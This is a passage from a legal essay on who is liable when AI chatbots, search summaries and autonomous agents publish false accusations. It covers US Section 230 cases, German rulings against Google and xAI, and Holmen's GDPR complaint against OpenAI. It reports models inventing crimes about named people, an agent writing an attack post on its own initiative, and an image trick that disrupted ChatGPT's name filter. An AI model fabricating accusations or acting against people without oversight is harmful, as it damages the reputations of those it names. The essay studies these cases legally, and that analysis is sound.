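Section 230 may not protect a platform that breaks a promise to remove a post. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her that invited strangers to contact her for sex. She asked Yahoo several times to remove them. A director finally promised to see to it personally, but the profiles stayed up for about two more months. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a claim that Yahoo had been negligent, but not a claim that it had broken its promise. Zeran had a promise too, but his lawyers did not build the case around it.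 If the platform's support team tells Calder that it will delete the post, she should ask for that in writing.

Most hosts can also be persuaded. A platform that removes the post takes almost no legal risk, because Section 230 protects decisions to remove content as well as decisions to publish it. Some hosts will remove a post after a judgment against its author, even though they don't have to. For others, a letter from Calder's old school might be enough. But a host can refuse without giving a reason, and Calder has nowhere to appeal.

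### Congress and the appeal courts

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would remove Section 230's protection when a claim concerns a service's own use or supply of generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it that December without a formal vote, but Senator Ted Cruz objected. The bill would settle the argument about chatbots and AI Overviews in favour of the people they defame. It would probably not affect the host of the school blog, which neither used nor supplied the AI.

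Repealing Section 230 would remove the host's immunity. In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to repeal it two years after enactment, partly to force Congress to agree on a replacement. The bill doesn't appear to have become law by early December 2026. Apart from a 2025 statute on intimate images, federal law still doesn't require a host to take down a false post when the person it describes complains.

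Even full repeal of Section 230 would not give Calder a right to removal. In *Section 230*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, Brannon and Holmes (2024) think the First Amendment might block some claims over a service's decision to host other people's speech, though it would probably protect services less than the statute does. Calder would presumably have to show at least that the platform knew, or should have known, that the post was false. The rule in *Blockowicz* would also still apply, so she would have to sue the host rather than just send it a judgment against someone else.

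Appeals courts still apply the statute to ordinary user posts. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that it barred claims that Facebook had spread material inciting violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, as Mealey's reported in *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026). Other courts have been less protective of recommendation systems. The Third Circuit decided in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that videos TikTok's algorithm had chosen for a ten-year-old girl were TikTok's own speech. If more courts adopted that reasoning, a search engine or social network that recommended the post about Calder to new readers might lose its immunity even though it didn't write the post.

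No federal appeals court appears to have ruled on text written by generative AI, and a recent procedural decision makes an early ruling less likely. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed an appeal by Meta in a case about children's use of Instagram and Facebook, holding that a company that loses a Section 230 argument at the start of a case can't appeal immediately. The California Attorney General celebrated the decision in a statement (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that even services with a good defence will now face long and expensive lawsuits, which would be a serious burden for a small forum. The decision also helps plaintiffs who rely on *Bouck*, because a developer that loses its Section 230 argument at the start must hand over its records or settle.

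Investors in two cases much like *Bouck* have appealed, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026). They lost under the securities statute, so the Ninth Circuit can rule on their appeals without deciding who wrote the advertisements.

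## A German order against Google: the Munich judgment of May 2026

American plaintiffs like James Keene and Wolf River Electric have to prove that somebody was at least careless. German law doesn't require this of a person who only wants a false statement stopped. Two Munich publishers used that rule against Google in 2026 and got a court order less than four months after their first letter of complaint.

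### The false summaries

The plaintiffs are a publishing house, which has 12 imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary, which mainly publishes books and magazines on technology and history. According to the regional court's judgment, LG München I (2026), when someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", a German word for a scam.

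On 20 January 2026 the search produced an AI Overview that began with "yes". According to this summary, the publishers were known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscriptions, kept demanding money from people who had already paid, and changed names and web addresses to make themselves harder to trace. Advice for victims followed. A search on 26 January produced a similar text, with the added claim that the shop billed people on the basis of phone calls that had never happened. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning, which was about a different business and didn't mention the publishers. Google's software had apparently confused the publishers with unrelated companies, much as it had confused the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac with another man.

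On 2 February the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google by letter and email, demanding a signed promise not to repeat the text, with a penalty for any breach. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the lawyers filled in. On 10 February the search still returned a text similar in the important points, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the hearing on 23 April the overview had changed and now included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

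On 28 May the court ordered Google to stop making or spreading most of the claims. It can fine Google up to €250,000 for each breach, and the money goes to the state, not the publishers. It can also order the detention of Google's managers for up to six months.

### Whose statement it was

The publishers relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets owners demand that others stop interfering with their property. German courts have long applied it to reputation too. They distinguish direct interferers, who cause the harm by their own conduct, from indirect ones, who contribute to harm that somebody else causes. Search engines have usually counted as indirect interferers, so they must act only after someone points out an obvious violation.

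Google wanted the same treatment for its AI Overviews. It argued that its software only displays other people's information. It also argued that the publishers' letter had not revealed an obvious violation, because Google could not know whether the publishers had ties to the other companies.

The court disagreed because, unlike a list of links, the overview answered the question with "yes", arranged the material under its own headings and ended with advice, in a structure that none of the linked pages had. The court put most weight on the accusations that appeared on none of those pages, which neither connected the publishers with the other companies nor accused them of switching names. It treated the text as Google's own statement because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

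Google also cited two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court had refused to make search engines check pages in advance, because nobody could find anything on the internet without search engines and because a search company has no contact with the people who wrote the pages. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews. In their view, an AI Overview is a convenience because people can manage perfectly well with links alone, and Google can compare its own summary with the cited pages without contacting anyone.

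The earlier decision, from 2013, concerned autocomplete suggestions that paired a businessman's name with "Scientology" and "fraud". The Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible for its suggestions in principle, but only once Google knew of a possible violation. The Munich court distinguished overviews from suggestions because an overview answers the user's question rather than proposing one.

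Finally, the court argued that the publishers had no one else to sue, because the law firm and the other linked sites had never accused them of anything. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim of a falsehood that takes some checking would have no one to hold responsible. The same reasoning could help victims in claims against an agent's operator and developer if each blames the other.

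This reasoning fits claims that a chatbot invents much better than claims it repeats. Suppose that Ruth Calder, the teacher in the running example, works in Aachen, and a chatbot accurately summarises the blog post about the trip fund. The accusation appears in the source and she can pursue the blog's operator, so there is no gap to fill. She would have to rely on arguing that the chatbot had put the story in its own words. German courts, including the Munich court in this judgment, are cautious about treating someone as having adopted another person's statement. A developer is therefore probably safer when its chatbot repeats a falsehood than when it invents one, as under Section 230.

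The court also suggested that Google's duty to check might begin only when it receives a complaint, but it left the question open because the publishers had complained twice. It refused to limit that duty to obvious violations, so a developer that receives a complaint in Germany can't safely reply that the error was hard to spot.

### Links, disclaimers and opinions

At the hearing Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered with a rule from press law. Because many people read only a newspaper's front page, a publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview also made sense by itself, and it contained no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that if users had to check every link, the summary would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

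This is nearly the opposite of *Walters*, where disclaimers helped OpenAI, though Riehl had seen many more warnings than someone reading an overview would see. The German approach is more realistic about ordinary searchers, who almost never open the sources.

Google also had to prove that the most damaging claims were true. Under a rule that German courts borrow from criminal defamation law, a person who makes a factual claim that harms someone's reputation has to prove it. Google produced bad customer reviews, but anonymous reviews did not prove anything, and these were about poor service, not about people being tricked into subscriptions. The publishers supplied a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other companies. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the statement came from the German book trade association.

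The publishers lost on two points. The court found that a supposed link with a debt collection agency wasn't damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, so the publishers had to prove it false, and they hadn't. Another claim, about selling subscriptions and collecting debts in a dubious way, did not appear in either overview. Readers might have inferred it, but the court would not issue an order against Google over readers' own conclusions. Each publisher therefore had to pay 10% of the court costs, and Google the rest.

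The court treated some of the accusations as opinions, including the general charge of dubious practices. German constitutional law protects harsh and even baseless opinions, but it did not protect Google because the opinion rested on a false connection with other companies. The judges also gave the opinion less weight because a program had produced it, nobody at Google held it, and offering AI search was mainly a commercial activity.

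That passage would interest Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer. An American court would probably treat the agent's charge of "ego and insecurity" as protected opinion, but a German court might protect it less if no human held that opinion. Shambaugh would still have some difficulty, because the opinion rested at least partly on true facts and the operator of MJ Rathbun was not running a business. Nobody has tried this argument in a case about an agent.

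### An order without fault, and without damages

The court said explicitly that an interferer is responsible regardless of fault, so it didn't matter how well Google had tested its model or whether any employee knew about the publishers. This makes sense for an order that only governs future conduct. The publishers weren't asking for compensation for a past mistake, and a company isn't entitled to keep spreading a falsehood.

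Under section 1004, someone attacked by an agent would not have to prove the operator's state of mind, which is the hardest part of an American case. The operator could have to take down a post he had never read, because he set the agent running and can stop it. The developer's liability is less certain, because it controls the model but not the blog. The Munich judgment concerned a company that controlled both the software and the page where the text appeared, so applying it to an operator or a developer is an inference.

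Google also argued that there was no risk of repetition, because its system had since changed and the text no longer appeared. Under German law, however, someone who has made an unlawful statement normally has to sign a promise not to repeat it, with a penalty for breaking it, before a court will accept that the risk has passed. Google hadn't signed one. The court added that, given how the algorithms work, nobody could rule out that the claims would come back, so the system's unpredictability counted against Google. Keene alleges that one of the claims about him did come back.

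The order covers only the claims it lists, in the context of the two overviews. German courts generally extend such orders to rewordings that keep the core of a forbidden statement, which helps because the model's wording varies, but a new accusation would need a new complaint. Fault would also matter again if the publishers asked for a fine, because German courts fine only a party that is to blame for the breach. Google could then argue that it had done everything reasonable to keep the claims out, and the court would face the same question about filters that Starbuck and Google are disputing in Delaware.

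The publishers got no money either. They had asked for an interim order, which a court grants quickly, based on sworn statements and documents, without a full trial. To get damages, they would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit and show their loss and either intent or negligence. A retraction would normally have to wait for that lawsuit too, so the order does not correct what people read in the overviews in January.

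Google had asked the court to confine the order to Germany, but the court refused because courts in other EU countries recognise such judgments. In the United States, however, a 2010 statute, the SPEECH Act, stops courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment that is inconsistent with the First Amendment or Section 230. This matters little with Google, which has a large business in Europe to protect. But if a German teacher won an order against an operator in Ohio, the operator might be able to ignore it.

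### From companies to individuals

The plaintiffs were companies, and German law protects a company's reputation by extending a right that belongs first to human beings. An individual has at least as strong a claim, because the constitutional guarantee of human dignity also supports it. Individuals can also get compensation for a grave violation, which German courts generally don't award to companies, though this again requires fault. And they can use data protection law, which the Munich court set aside only because the plaintiffs were not natural persons.

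The first individual to benefit seems to have been a doctor whose case the regional court in Aachen decided on 24 September 2026 (Pfitzer 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). He had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital until June. On 28 August a colleague told him about a search for his name together with "Freistellung", meaning release from one's duties. The answer from Google's AI Mode was that he had been released from his duties, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits, all of which had happened to another former professor.

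He wrote to Google the same day. Google replied that it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter on 15 September had no effect. On 24 September, less than four weeks after he first wrote to Google, the court prohibited all three versions of the text he had complained about. His main evidence was his own sworn statement, but the judges also already knew that the person prosecuted was someone else.

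The Aachen court followed Munich in holding Google responsible for what its AI writes. It also stressed that Google knew of the error and had refused to act. The court reasoned that Google could have checked the claims by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have concluded that they were false. That may have been true here, but it is a poor test in general. Models often repeat their mistakes when challenged, and a model that accepts objections too easily would also withdraw true statements whenever someone guilty complained. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court proposed, is more reliable.

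This remedy would suit Calder well if she applied quickly. Pfitzer warns that if someone waits too long, the court may find that the matter is no longer urgent. Even then, she could still bring an ordinary lawsuit. But an order against Google would bind only Google, so if other chatbots repeated the story, she would have to complain to each developer separately.

### Grok and the Hamburg order

The German case closest to an agent's post predates the Munich judgment. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X and replies publicly when users tag it with a question. No one at xAI approves the replies. In 2025 Grok stated that Campact, a German campaigning organisation, received taxpayers' money, but Campact is funded by donations. On 23 September the regional court in Hamburg issued an interim order prohibiting xAI from repeating the claim. The court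 held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by publishing it through the Grok account.

The Munich judges had to explain at length why a summary on a results page was more than a list of other people's content. That question was mostly settled in the Hamburg case about Grok, because a post belongs to whoever runs the account that published it. The same question would arise for the blog about local schools, and its operator could hardly deny that the blog was his. But Grok was replying to a user's question, whereas MJ Rathbun chose its own subject. xAI was also both developer and operator, so the Hamburg court did not have to divide responsibility between the two roles.

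Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, groups the Munich and Hamburg decisions with rulings from Frankfurt and Hamm and sees them all heading the same way. That is broadly fair, but the Frankfurt court only accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, and it dismissed the case because the summary was not false. In Hamm the defendant was a company running a medical practice's website, and its chatbot had made false statements to patients. The Hamm ruling, which isn't final, matters for operators because many of them will be small businesses using someone else's model.

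### When the host has to act

The Munich court also held that Google couldn't use the hosting exemption in the EU's Digital Services Act for text that its own AI had written. The act, which has applied in full since February 2024, limits the liability of companies that only store or transmit other people's content. A host isn't liable for what its users store if it doesn't know that the material is illegal, or if it removes the material promptly once it knows.

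The platform that stores the blog about local schools could use it, but only until Calder complains. Every host in the EU has to provide an easy way to report illegal content online. A report counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. "This post is a lie" probably wouldn't be enough, but a link to the post with the letter from her old school attached might be. If the host then leaves the post up, it can become liable under national law like others who spread a defamatory statement.

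This is the rule that Judge Wilkinson rejected in *Zeran*, partly because he feared that hosts would delete too much. The Digital Services Act tries to limit that danger. Hosts must tell the author why they have removed a post. Larger platforms must also let both sides challenge a decision, and must stop processing reports from people who keep sending plainly unfounded ones. These safeguards seem sensible, though an agent that files each complaint under a new name would evade the last one.

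The exemption protects a host from liability but not from a court order to remove something. So a German court can order a host to take down a post, which the California Supreme Court refused to do to Yelp. Calder would have to name the host as a party, and the host could defend itself. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), about insults to an Austrian politician, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to make a host also remove posts with the same or equivalent wording, as long as the host doesn't have to make its own judgement about each one. That would help if agents had copied the trip fund story across one platform. The order wouldn't extend to other hosts, and the Digital Services Act forbids a general duty to monitor everything users post.

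### What *Russmedia* adds

For personal data, the Court of Justice went much further in *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025. In 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement on a Romanian classified ads site that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included photographs of her and her phone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. A local court awarded her €7,000, an appeal court overturned the award because it considered the site only a host, and a higher court asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

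The Court held that the site's owner was responsible for the personal data in the advertisement, jointly with whoever had placed it, partly because its terms let it use, alter and pass on advertisements for its own purposes. The owner therefore had duties before publication as well as after a complaint. It had to identify advertisements that contained sensitive data, check whether the advertiser was the person described and, if not, refuse to publish unless that person had explicitly consented or another legal exception applied. It also had to take security measures against copying. It could not rely on the host exemption to avoid these duties.

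*Russmedia* concerned the older directive on electronic commerce, but the Digital Services Act also leaves data protection law untouched, so the result should be the same under the Act. If courts applied the ruling to blogs and social networks, a host would have to stop an agent's post about a named person's illness before anyone saw it, which no American law requires. But people often write truthfully about other people's health and politics, and a host that has to verify consent may find it easier to refuse such posts. How far the ruling extends beyond classified ads is unsettled.

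Calder would probably gain less than a victim of sexual lies from the duty to check in advance, because the Court applied that duty to sensitive data. The EU's definition of sensitive data includes health, sex life, religion and political opinions, while accusations of crime come under a separate provision. A false story about theft may therefore stay online until she complains.

### Google's objections and its appeal

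On 12 June Google said it would appeal against the Munich judgment. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the case "focuses on specific and narrow errors" and not on how AI Overviews work in general. The company said the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate, and that they sometimes miss context, as other search features do. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* points out that Google didn't explain how it distinguishes this answer from AI Overviews as a whole.

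An overall accuracy rate would be relevant to negligence, but it is a weak reply to an order that doesn't depend on fault and covers only the false claims. Google could better rely on the Federal Court of Justice's caution about treating a search company as the author of what it displays, especially where an overview stays close to its sources. It can also argue that the judges were too quick to call checking easy. Comparing one summary with a few pages is simple after a complaint, but Google writes a new summary for each search.

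The order remains in force during the appeal, and no appeal ruling appears to have come out by early December 2026. The higher regional court in Munich will make the final decision on the interim order, because German procedure doesn't allow a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice in such cases. Other courts are free to disagree in the meantime. The Federal Court of Justice's first judgment on who is responsible for a machine's false statements may well come in a case from Hamm, where the court allowed an appeal (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026). That case is about misleading patients under competition law, so the judgment may not settle the question of reputation.

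## Correcting what a model says: Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint against OpenAI

The Munich publishers could not use data protection law because they were companies. Individuals can use it even if nobody else has seen the false statement. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, is relying on it in his complaint against OpenAI about an answer ChatGPT gave him.

In August 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*, Holmen asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" among other prompts. It described him as the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that a court had convicted him of murdering them and trying to murder his third son, and sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

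Holmen has never faced a criminal charge, but he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap between them was about right. He wrote to OpenAI and got a standard reply. noyb, a data protection group in Vienna founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, then took up his case. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that Holmen was most scared that "someone could read this output and believe it is true".

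### The rights he is using

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies in Norway. It covers any information relating to an identifiable person, whether true or false. Whoever decides why and how to use the information is its "controller" and is responsible for complying with the GDPR.

Article 5 requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have false data about them corrected (rectification). Article 17 gives them the right to have data erased in certain cases, such as when the controller has used it unlawfully, unless freedom of expression requires keeping it. People also use Article 17 to have pages delisted from searches for their name. A controller normally has a month to respond to a request.

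OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, which helped it defend against Mark Walters's lawsuit in Georgia. European regulators have given such warnings less weight. Their joint task force on ChatGPT concluded in 2024 that warnings help people avoid misreading the output but do not satisfy the duty of accuracy, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. The duty depends on the purpose of the data, so OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is meant to produce plausible text, not to look people up. That argument is hard to sustain because ChatGPT answers questions about who people are.

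noyb's *Complaint* (2025) relies only on the accuracy rule in Article 5. It asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to "fine-tune" its model, meaning to train it further, so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a temporary limit on OpenAI's use of his data and suggests a fine. Holmen would not receive any of the fine. For compensation he would have to go to court and prove that he had suffered harm, although the EU's Court of Justice has held that the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness.

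### Where the complaint stands

noyb filed the complaint with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. When a company operates across Europe, the authority in the country of its main European establishment normally takes the lead, and OpenAI's is in Dublin. noyb tried to avoid this by naming only OpenAI's American operating company. It argued that the Irish office mostly did sales and had no real control over the model, and it accused the Irish regulator of offering "protection by inaction".

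The tactic failed, and noyb's record of the case shows that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by 30 June 2025. The record has no later entry, and noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing. The Aachen court issued its order for the doctor in less than four weeks.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 16,160 new cases, 45% more than in 2024, and 11,734 concluded. Many people had used AI to prepare their complaints, which made the paperwork longer and more complicated. If agents started defaming people in large numbers, the Commission would receive many of the complaints, and people would probably use agents to help write them.

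It also tries to prevent problems before products launch. In 2025 it reviewed ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant, and asked for improvements. It describes the resulting changes as clearer notices to users, including a reminder to monitor the agent. OpenAI had already trained the agent to ask for confirmation before significant actions. These measures might make an operator more careful, but they give no rights to a stranger whom the agent writes about.

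### Why there is nothing obvious to correct

If a bank has the wrong date of birth for a customer, an employee can find the entry and change it, but a language model has no such entry. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which together determine what text the model is likely to produce next. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by Hamburg's data protection authority, gives the example of a woman called Mia Müller. A model splits her name into fragments such as "Mü" and "ller" and learns that in some contexts the second often follows the first, but it does not store "Mia Müller" as a unit.

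noyb had already met this problem in April 2024, when it complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. He was Schrems himself, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block data in response to certain prompts.

ChatGPT's answers also vary. The Decoder could not reproduce the murder story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and noted that Holmen's earlier prompts might have influenced the answer. noyb replied that ChatGPT's memory function had been off and that the answer could be reproduced from other accounts, but it did not publish evidence for this. If nobody can reliably reproduce a false statement, it is hard to check whether the developer has fixed it. If one in every 1,000 answers, on average, contained a murder accusation, a regulator who asked 1,000 times would still have about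 a 37% chance of seeing none. The regulator would have to ask about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A model can also make a false statement out of true facts. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes a journalist who had reported on court cases for years. A chatbot said he had committed the crimes he covered. His name did appear beside those crimes, but only because he wrote the articles. Deleting the articles would remove the basis for the mistake, but it would also erase the record of his work.

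It isn't clear whether this happened to Holmen. The true details suggest that ChatGPT had learned something about his family, but they could be a coincidence. Suppose that a model inventing a Norwegian father would choose Trondheim one time in ten, three children one time in four, and all boys one time in eight. It would get all three details right about once in 320 attempts. That is unlikely for any particular man, but many people have asked chatbots about themselves, and those whose false stories include accurate details are more likely to go to a lawyer.

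These difficulties mostly disappear with an agent's blog post. The operator can edit the post about Ruth Calder, so rectification and erasure fit it about as well as they fit the bank's records. If she lived in the EU, she could demand both from him. He could not claim that the blog was a private hobby outside the GDPR, because the Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that publishing on the open internet is not a purely personal activity. He might claim the exemption for journalism. No regulator appears to have decided a case about a post by an autonomous agent.

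### Blocking a name

The simplest fix is a filter that stops the chatbot whenever a particular name comes up. Christakis's *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR* cites press reports about two people who were early candidates for such a filter. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had once worked for a banknote printing company and reported that it was bribing foreign officials. In 2023 ChatGPT stated that he had gone to prison for the bribery. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI but never did. The other was Jonathan Turley, a law professor in Washington. In reply to Eugene Volokh, who was researching chatbots and defamation, ChatGPT stated that Turley had sexually harassed a student on a trip to Alaska. The trip never took place, and the *Washington Post* article that ChatGPT cited didn't exist.

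Hood and Turley were among the people whose names made ChatGPT break off its answers in late 2024. Others included Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, and "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and the company lifted that block.

A name filter is quick and works however the model words the accusation, but it also blocks accurate and harmless uses of the name. ChatGPT could no longer tell anyone that Hood had exposed the bribery, which he would presumably like people to know, and a teacher with a David Mayer in her class could not have used it to sort the class list. Strangers can also use a block to disrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer who tests how people can manipulate models, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in an image, and ChatGPT stopped working when he uploaded it.

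The filter misses any description that identifies the person without the name, such as "the mayor who used to work for the banknote printer". It also sits outside the model, so other software running on the same model, including agents, may not have it.

The drawbacks of filtering a name vary a lot from person to person. Filtering Holmen's name would take almost nothing away from other users, because the name is unusual and he has no public career. Filtering "John Smith" would be absurd because so many people share the name. A head teacher might see a chatbot's refusal to discuss Calder as a bad sign, especially if people come to know that the blocked names belong to people whom chatbots have accused of something.

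### Blocking an accusation

A more precise filter would let the chatbot discuss Holmen but not call him a murderer. A second program would compare each draft answer with a list of claims that the developer knows to be false. This method keeps the true information and doesn't affect namesakes much, provided the program can tell people apart. The program also needs to recognise paraphrases, translations and answers that only hint at the crime. Users have to wait for the check or risk seeing an answer disappear halfway through. The developer also has to keep a list of serious false accusations against named people, which would be damaging if it leaked.

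The filter's main weakness is that it blocks only what somebody has already reported. If the model later describes Holmen as a fraudster, he has to find out and complain again. Robby Starbuck's list of 22 statements, in which the crimes and victims change, shows how tiring that could become.

A general rule, such as requiring a source for any accusation of crime against a named person, would avoid this. It would have stopped the answer about Holmen before he had any reason to complain, and it would protect people who never learn what a chatbot tells others about them. According to PPC Land, the French regulator similarly advises developers who use filters to prefer general rules against producing personal data to simple blacklists. But chatbots would then sometimes refuse to discuss real convictions, which matters if the convicted person is running for office.

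### Looking the person up

Web search seems to have ended the murder story. After Holmen's question, OpenAI changed ChatGPT so that it searches the internet when someone asks who a person is. noyb accepts that ChatGPT has since stopped calling him a murderer. OpenAI told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*).

Web search works for Holmen because no web page accuses him of anything. It would make things worse for Calder, who is accused on a web page, unless the chatbot also found her rebuttal. It can also bring in pages about somebody else, as happened to the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. It helps only when the software uses it, and an agent writing a blog post may rely on the model alone.

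noyb's remaining complaint is that false data may still be inside the model even if ChatGPT no longer repeats it, and that the GDPR covers internal data too. That may sound like a technicality, since nobody can think less of Holmen because of numbers on a server. But in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a falsehood that a model no longer stated still affected its decisions, which could matter to Holmen if an employer used one to rank applicants.

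### Changing the model itself

Developers can try to remove the falsehood from the weights, for example through model editing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues traced which parts of a model were most active in recalling a fact, then calculated a small change to the weights in one layer so that the model would give a different answer. One edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when they reworded the question.

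Later tests found model editing less reliable. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier tests had inflated success rates by feeding the model parts of the correct answer as it responded. When the model had to answer by itself, as it would for a real user, editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in the earlier reports. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), Patil, Hase and Bansal recovered supposedly deleted facts from an edited model 38% of the time, partly by inspecting its internal layers and partly by rephrasing the questions.

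A second approach is unlearning, in which the developer trains the model further so that it becomes worse at reproducing chosen material but keeps its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an unlearned model is compressed by storing its weights less precisely, which people often do to run models on cheaper computers. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but 83% after compression. A deletion that looks successful to the developer could therefore be mostly undone when an operator runs a compressed copy at home, even if the operator isn't trying to recover the material.

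Deeb and Roger (2024) found something similar in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on other such facts that could not be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, which suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

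All these experiments concern facts that a model had learned from text. Calder's case is roughly like this if a developer has trained on the blog post. Holmen's is different, because there is probably no text accusing him of murder and so nothing specific to unlearn. Editing doesn't suit him much better, since a developer would need a true fact to replace the false one, and the model's accurate answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" would be "I don't know."

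It may be most useful to read noyb's request as asking for a model trained to give that answer more often. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, examined how one of the company's Claude models handles names. By default the model declined to answer, but signals that a name was familiar switched this default off. Some false answers seemed to arise when a name was familiar enough to do this but the model had learned almost nothing else about the person. Nobody has shown that this happened with Holmen. If it did, the fix would be to make the default harder to switch off for everyone, which would also protect people who have never complained.

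The most drastic option is to train a new model without the offending text. noyb argues that nothing else would let Holmen be sure that the data has gone. But the story about him was never in the training text, so leaving text out would not remove it, and a new model could invent another one. Retraining makes more sense for Calder, because the developer could leave out the post. It would have to find every copy first, and the old model would keep its version for as long as anyone used it. Retraining for one person would also be disproportionate, since OpenAI's Sam Altman put the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million. Developers train new models regularly anyway, though, and the French regulator suggests handling many requests at once through periodic retraining, according to PPC Land.

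### Withdrawing a model

Google's response went beyond filtering after Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained in October 2025. Somebody had asked Gemma, the model behind many of the statements about Starbuck, whether Blackburn had ever been accused of rape. Gemma produced a false story about an accusation by a state trooper during a 1987 campaign for the state senate. Blackburn first ran for the state senate in 1998. The links Gemma cited led to error pages or unrelated articles.

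Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. The company said that Gemma was a tool for developers and that other people had been using it to ask factual questions. Developers could still use the model through their own software.

This result came quickly, but few complainants can summon a Google executive to a hearing. It was also incomplete, because Google publishes Gemma's weights and cannot retrieve or alter the copies people download. An agent running on a downloaded copy would not receive a later correction unless its operator installed it, and Google's filters would not apply to it. Only the operator, or the host of the page where the falsehood appears, can reliably stop a falsehood from such an agent.

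### Whether a model contains personal data

Regulators disagree about whether the rights to rectification and erasure apply to the model itself. The Hamburg authority thinks they don't, because the model holds only fragments of text and the statistical relations between them, none of which refers to a particular person. It acknowledges that researchers have extracted personal details from models, but argues that this usually takes a specialised attack and unreasonable effort. It adds that plausible details in an answer might match the training data by coincidence. The Danish authority took a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

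The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities decide common positions, took a stricter line in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It accepted that models usually contain no separate records but thought personal data could remain "absorbed" in the parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting the personal data of anyone in its training data, whether by an attack or an ordinary question, is insignificant. Authorities have to decide this case by case. A model designed to answer questions about particular people with data from its training cannot be anonymous.

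*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise argues that models which memorise personal data are themselves personal data. The EDPB's test seems better than Hamburg's, since people regularly get personal details out of chatbots with one plain question. But it concerns people whose data was used in training, and it is awkward to apply to a murder that never happened. The Board does mention that a model can produce inaccurate personal data through statistical inference, which is probably the closest it comes to Holmen's case.

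German regulators are still working out how people can exercise their rights over personal data in a model. In January 2026, Bortnikov and Gosten of the federal data protection authority presented the results of a consultation in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*. One of the consultation's three main topics was how to guarantee access, correction and erasure for data that a model has memorised. Private individuals sent only 7% of the responses, while industry and professional associations sent 36%. According to later official guidance, summarised in Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026), information stored in a model as statistical patterns is hard to find, change or remove.

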